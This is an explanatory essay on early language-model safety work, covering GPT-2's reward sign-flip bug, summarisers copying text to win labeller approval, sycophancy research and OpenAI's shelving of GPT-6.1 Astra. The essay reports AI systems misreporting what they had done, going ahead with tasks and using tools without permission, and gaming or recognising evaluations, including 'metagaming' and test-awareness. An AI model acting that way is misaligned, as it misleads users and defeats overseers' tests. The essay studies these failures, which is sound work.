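*x* is the passage, *y* is the continuation, and *r* is the reward model's score. The probability of the continuation was *ρ* before this training and is *π* after it. The last term penalizes drifting from the original model, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a GPT-2 trained to sound cheerful wrote things like "flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

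During one reorganisation of the code, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, because the penalty for drifting away from ordinary English would have become a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals cancelled out. In effect, the program was now maximising

$$-r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

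GPT-2 was therefore learning to write fluent text that the labellers would hate. With the correct formula, perfect training gives each continuation a probability proportional to $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$. The bug changes this to $\rho\,e^{-r/\beta}$. For example, two continuations might start out equally likely, with scores *r* of 2 and −2. If *β* is 1, correct training makes the better one $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely as the worse one, and the bug does the reverse. The text stays fluent in both cases because the original probability of gibberish, *ρ*, was almost zero.

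The researchers had told the labellers to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. So GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the passage. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished. OpenAI wrote in a post on its website, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". It suggested letting any labeller stop a training run, just as any worker in Toyota's factories can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

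GPT-2 learned what the faulty program rewarded. Nobody had misused the model, and it hadn't found a loophole. The episode was therefore an accident as Amodei and colleagues define the term, because their definition includes programming errors. It also fits the definition of misalignment, since GPT-2 could continue a story harmlessly before the run. The rule against explicit text made the result worse by giving the reversed training a clear target. A reward model that can recognise the worst text can be used to produce it, by accident or on purpose.

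The same paper reports something close to reward hacking. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human comparisons for each. The resulting models copied 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% of those in their news summaries straight from the original text. Labellers nevertheless preferred these summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles.

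Unlike the labellers, the researchers thought the human summaries conveyed the overall message better. They suspected that labellers in a hurry were only checking whether a sentence came from the source. Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the researchers read 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of each before the fine-tuning. GPT-2 had learned what the labellers rewarded, which was only partly what the researchers wanted, and the instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying.

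### Did the GPT-2 report mention it?

The November 2019 report on GPT-2 mentions neither the sign error nor the copying, and the September paper is not among its 82 references. The report's authors almost certainly knew of the work. Jeffrey Wu and Alec Radford co-wrote both documents. Ziegler and colleagues thanked Miles Brundage, the report's second author, for his comments, and OpenAI's post thanked Jack Clark, the report's third author, for feedback.

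Solaiman and colleagues also discussed ways to make text generators easier to control. They mentioned new training objectives and listed five examples, but left out OpenAI's own experiment, which would have fit naturally in the list.

OpenAI had described the accident on its own website about seven weeks earlier, so the omission was not concealment. The accident also involved an experimental copy, not the model that the report accompanied. Still, the report covered what other people, including extremists, might do by fine-tuning GPT-2, and Ziegler and colleagues had published code that applied their method to the smallest version. Someone fine-tuning GPT-2 for a good purpose would have benefited from knowing how badly it could go wrong by mistake.

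### Could a text generator misbehave?

One explanation for the gap is that the models couldn't act on their own. GPT-2 produced text when prompted, but it couldn't send an email or alter a file by itself. Amodei and colleagues had written in 2016 that systems that only give people recommendations usually have limited potential to cause harm. They were more concerned about systems that directly controlled something, such as an industrial process, where people can't necessarily correct a mistake.

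This is a good reason for not testing GPT-2 for influence-seeking, since the model showed no sign of having a goal of its own, let alone one it would protect from retraining. It is a much weaker reason for ignoring sycophancy, which requires only text.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) later traced where sycophancy comes from in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 saved versions of models from five families, ranging from base models, trained only to predict text, to finished assistants. They found two separate behaviours. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked sources by reliability in the same order as the assistants built from it. The base models largely did not abandon an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did.

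GPT-3 was a base model, and InstructGPT was trained further on human preferences. If the two models followed the same pattern, OpenAI could have found deference in GPT-3 in 2020 and both behaviours in InstructGPT in 2022. Yao and colleagues tested only models with public weights, so their results are indirect evidence about OpenAI's models. But they note that early measurements had already found sycophancy in models without preference training.

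GPT-2 would have been a poor subject for such a test because it rarely answered factual questions correctly and so had few correct answers to abandon.

### Were there any tests?

There was no test for deceptive alignment. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a robot on a grid behaves perfectly in every training run, so watching it in training would not reveal that it has a different goal. They argued that whether a model is pursuing a goal depends on its internal structure, and they considered the available methods for inspecting that structure too limited.

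Other kinds of conduct were easier to test. Ziegler and colleagues detected the copying simply by comparing the summaries with their sources. Solaiman and colleagues expected developers to need a set of bias probes, including some for "beliefs" in conspiracy theories. Questions asked with and without a hint from the user would have fitted easily into such a set. By late 2021 researchers could also build on the Codex experiment and TruthfulQA.

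The lack of tests explains little by itself. Developers had no tests for sycophancy largely because they hadn't tried to write any, though they had put considerable effort into other tests. For example, OpenAI recruited hundreds of people to judge GPT-3's news articles.

### What the writers were trying to decide

The purpose of the documents explains more, at least for 2019. Solaiman and colleagues' recommendations were all about publication. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights mainly needs to know what other people will do with them. A mistake in one of OpenAI's own training runs has little bearing on that, so it is understandable that the company kept the two subjects in separate papers. But someone who read only their report would have thought that GPT-2's risks came from its users and its training data.

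This can't explain the omission in the InstructGPT paper, which was about getting models to do what people want. A likelier reason is that Ouyang and colleagues relied heavily on human approval to evaluate their models, which is a poor way to detect flattery because a successfully flattered person approves. Ziegler and colleagues had already called it "perilous" to judge a model with the same pool of people who had trained it. The second group of labellers in the InstructGPT study solved only part of this problem, because new labellers may like flattery as much as the old ones.

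### Did speculative risks crowd out others?

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that worrying about what future models might do distracts from the data, labour and energy that go into present ones. Amodei and colleagues partly agreed. They thought talk of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative, and preferred problems researchers could already study in experiments. They also supported work on privacy, fairness and economics, and presented accidents as an additional subject.

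Most of the launch documents contained little about misalignment, so it can't have crowded out much else. In the Codex paper it was one of eight headings, alongside jobs, energy and the law. The claim that misuse crowded out other topics is more convincing, since the GPT-2 announcement gave more space to imagined misuse than to the bias the model already had.

The documents did neglect the subjects of the complaint. OpenAI published the 1,000 most common sources of GPT-2's training data but only a portion of the text, and Brown and colleagues did not say how many kilowatt-hours it took to train GPT-3. Labour received even less attention. Ziegler and colleagues explained that the company Scale AI checked its freelance labellers by mixing in questions that trusted labellers had already answered. They did not report what the freelancers earned, or how much of the explicit text from the faulty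 run anyone had to read. Their idea of a cord that any labeller could pull could have both stopped a bad training run and spared people from reading its output.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI again held back a model, this time because of the model's own conduct. The company said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety and confirmed that it would not release it, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October.

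Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

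In 2019, OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because of uses it could imagine, without measuring how much the model would help anyone. But it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results it could compare with those of an earlier model.

OpenAI could reduce the risk of other people misusing GPT-2 by keeping the weights on its own servers. This safeguard does much less against a model that misreports its own work, because the model can still mislead customers who use it through ChatGPT. The comparison also supports the view that GPT-2 was too limited for some of these problems to arise, since it carried out no tasks for its users and so had no actions to misreport.

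OpenAI now reports on such conduct in its launch documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026 for the model before GPT-6.1 Astra, has a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward its answer. In the launch post, OpenAI described a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is permitted to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without the finished product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

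Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, was more sceptical about its own results, concluding that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. The news site Transformer reports that Astra's written reasoning referred to being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Amodei and colleagues had pointed out the same weakness in trip wires ten years earlier. Running the tests more often wouldn't remove it, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would pass every time.
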